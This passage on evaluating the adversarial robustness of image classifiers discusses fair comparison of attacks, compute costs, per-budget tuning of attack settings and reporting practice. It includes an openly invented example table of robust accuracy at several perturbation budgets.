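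Researchers can use equal settings to measure the effect of one change, as in Jiang's tests of step size. To find out which of two complete attacks is stronger, they should give each the same compute for tuning and the same compute for the final run. Giving each the same number of trials can favour the attack whose trials use more compute.

Comparing defences fairly means running the same search on every model, even though it may select different settings for each. Carlini and colleagues warn against concluding that one defence is stronger against attack X and another against attack Y, since one of the attacks may be weak. They recommend instead comparing defences using the most effective of all the attacks on each example.

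### Cost and realistic attackers

One objection to retuning is the computation it requires. On MNIST, the most thorough attack by Mosbach and colleagues could take up to 2 billion gradient steps (1,000 images × 200 steps × 10,000 starts). With one start, the same attack needed at most 200,000 and still lowered the accuracy of the logit squeezing model from 70.6% to 39.0%. These figures exclude the search for settings. Even with a search at several budgets, successive halving and anchor budgets can keep the total computation close to that of a full curve with one fixed setting.

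An evaluator who has to run a reduced attack can state how much this changes the measured robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that its reduced version of AutoAttack, which leaves out FAB and takes 40 steps instead of 100, gives robust accuracies about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, so readers know not to rely on smaller differences. This correction works for models that already have a full result. On an unfamiliar defence, the error could be much larger, as it was when a strict time limit hid a 46-point drop on k-Winners-Take-All.

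Evaluators should tune attacks for each budget even though real attackers don't run sweeps over eight budgets. An attacker usually has one budget in mind and can spend all the available compute tuning for it, but the evaluator has to cover the whole range because different attackers may have different limits. An attacker with a copy of the model can also tune once and reuse the settings on many inputs.

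The objection is stronger when the attacker can only query someone else's system. In that case, the evaluator should count the tuning queries as part of the attack.

Some robustness tests are meant to find rare failures rather than to simulate a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one quickly. The strongest attack within the budget is the right one for these tests, however unlikely anyone is to carry it out.

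Even a retuned attack counts against a robustness claim only if it stays within the perturbation budget the claim covers. If a defence's designers claim robustness only up to 8/255, a successful attack at 32/255 gives users information about the model's limits but doesn't refute the claim.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish all of an attack's settings and how they chose them. For an attack tuned at several budgets, readers need the following information:

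- The search space, including the range of each setting, the loss functions, and any rule that ties the step size to ε.
- The number of trials for each model and budget, with the number of inputs, steps and restarts in each trial and any rule for stopping early.
- The data used to choose settings, and whether the final figures come from the same inputs or new ones.
- The settings chosen for each model at each budget.
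- Two robustness curves for each model, one with fixed settings and one with per-budget settings, and the budget at which the evaluator chose the fixed settings.

The last two items fit in a short table. In this invented example, every run starts at the original image and takes 20 steps. The fixed setting is a step size of 1/255, which the evaluator chose at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| ε | Step chosen at this budget | Robust accuracy, fixed settings | Robust accuracy, per-budget settings |
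|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5/255 | 76% | 75% |
| 8/255 | 1/255 | 42% | 42% |
| 16/255 | 2/255 | 24% | 17% |
| 32/255 | 4/255 | 20% | 1% |

With the fixed setting, a fifth of the images survive very large perturbations, but the second curve shows that nearly all of these fail once the steps are long enough to reach the edge of the budget. The fixed curve alone would therefore overstate the model's robustness. If the two curves had agreed, they would have shown that the fixed setting was good enough for this model over this range.

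The evaluator should publish the same table for the baseline, or at least use the lowest robust accuracy measured for it. If the baseline's designers reported 99% and a later attack lowered that to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say to compare against 80%. They also ask researchers to release code and trained models. One group that re-evaluated published defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.
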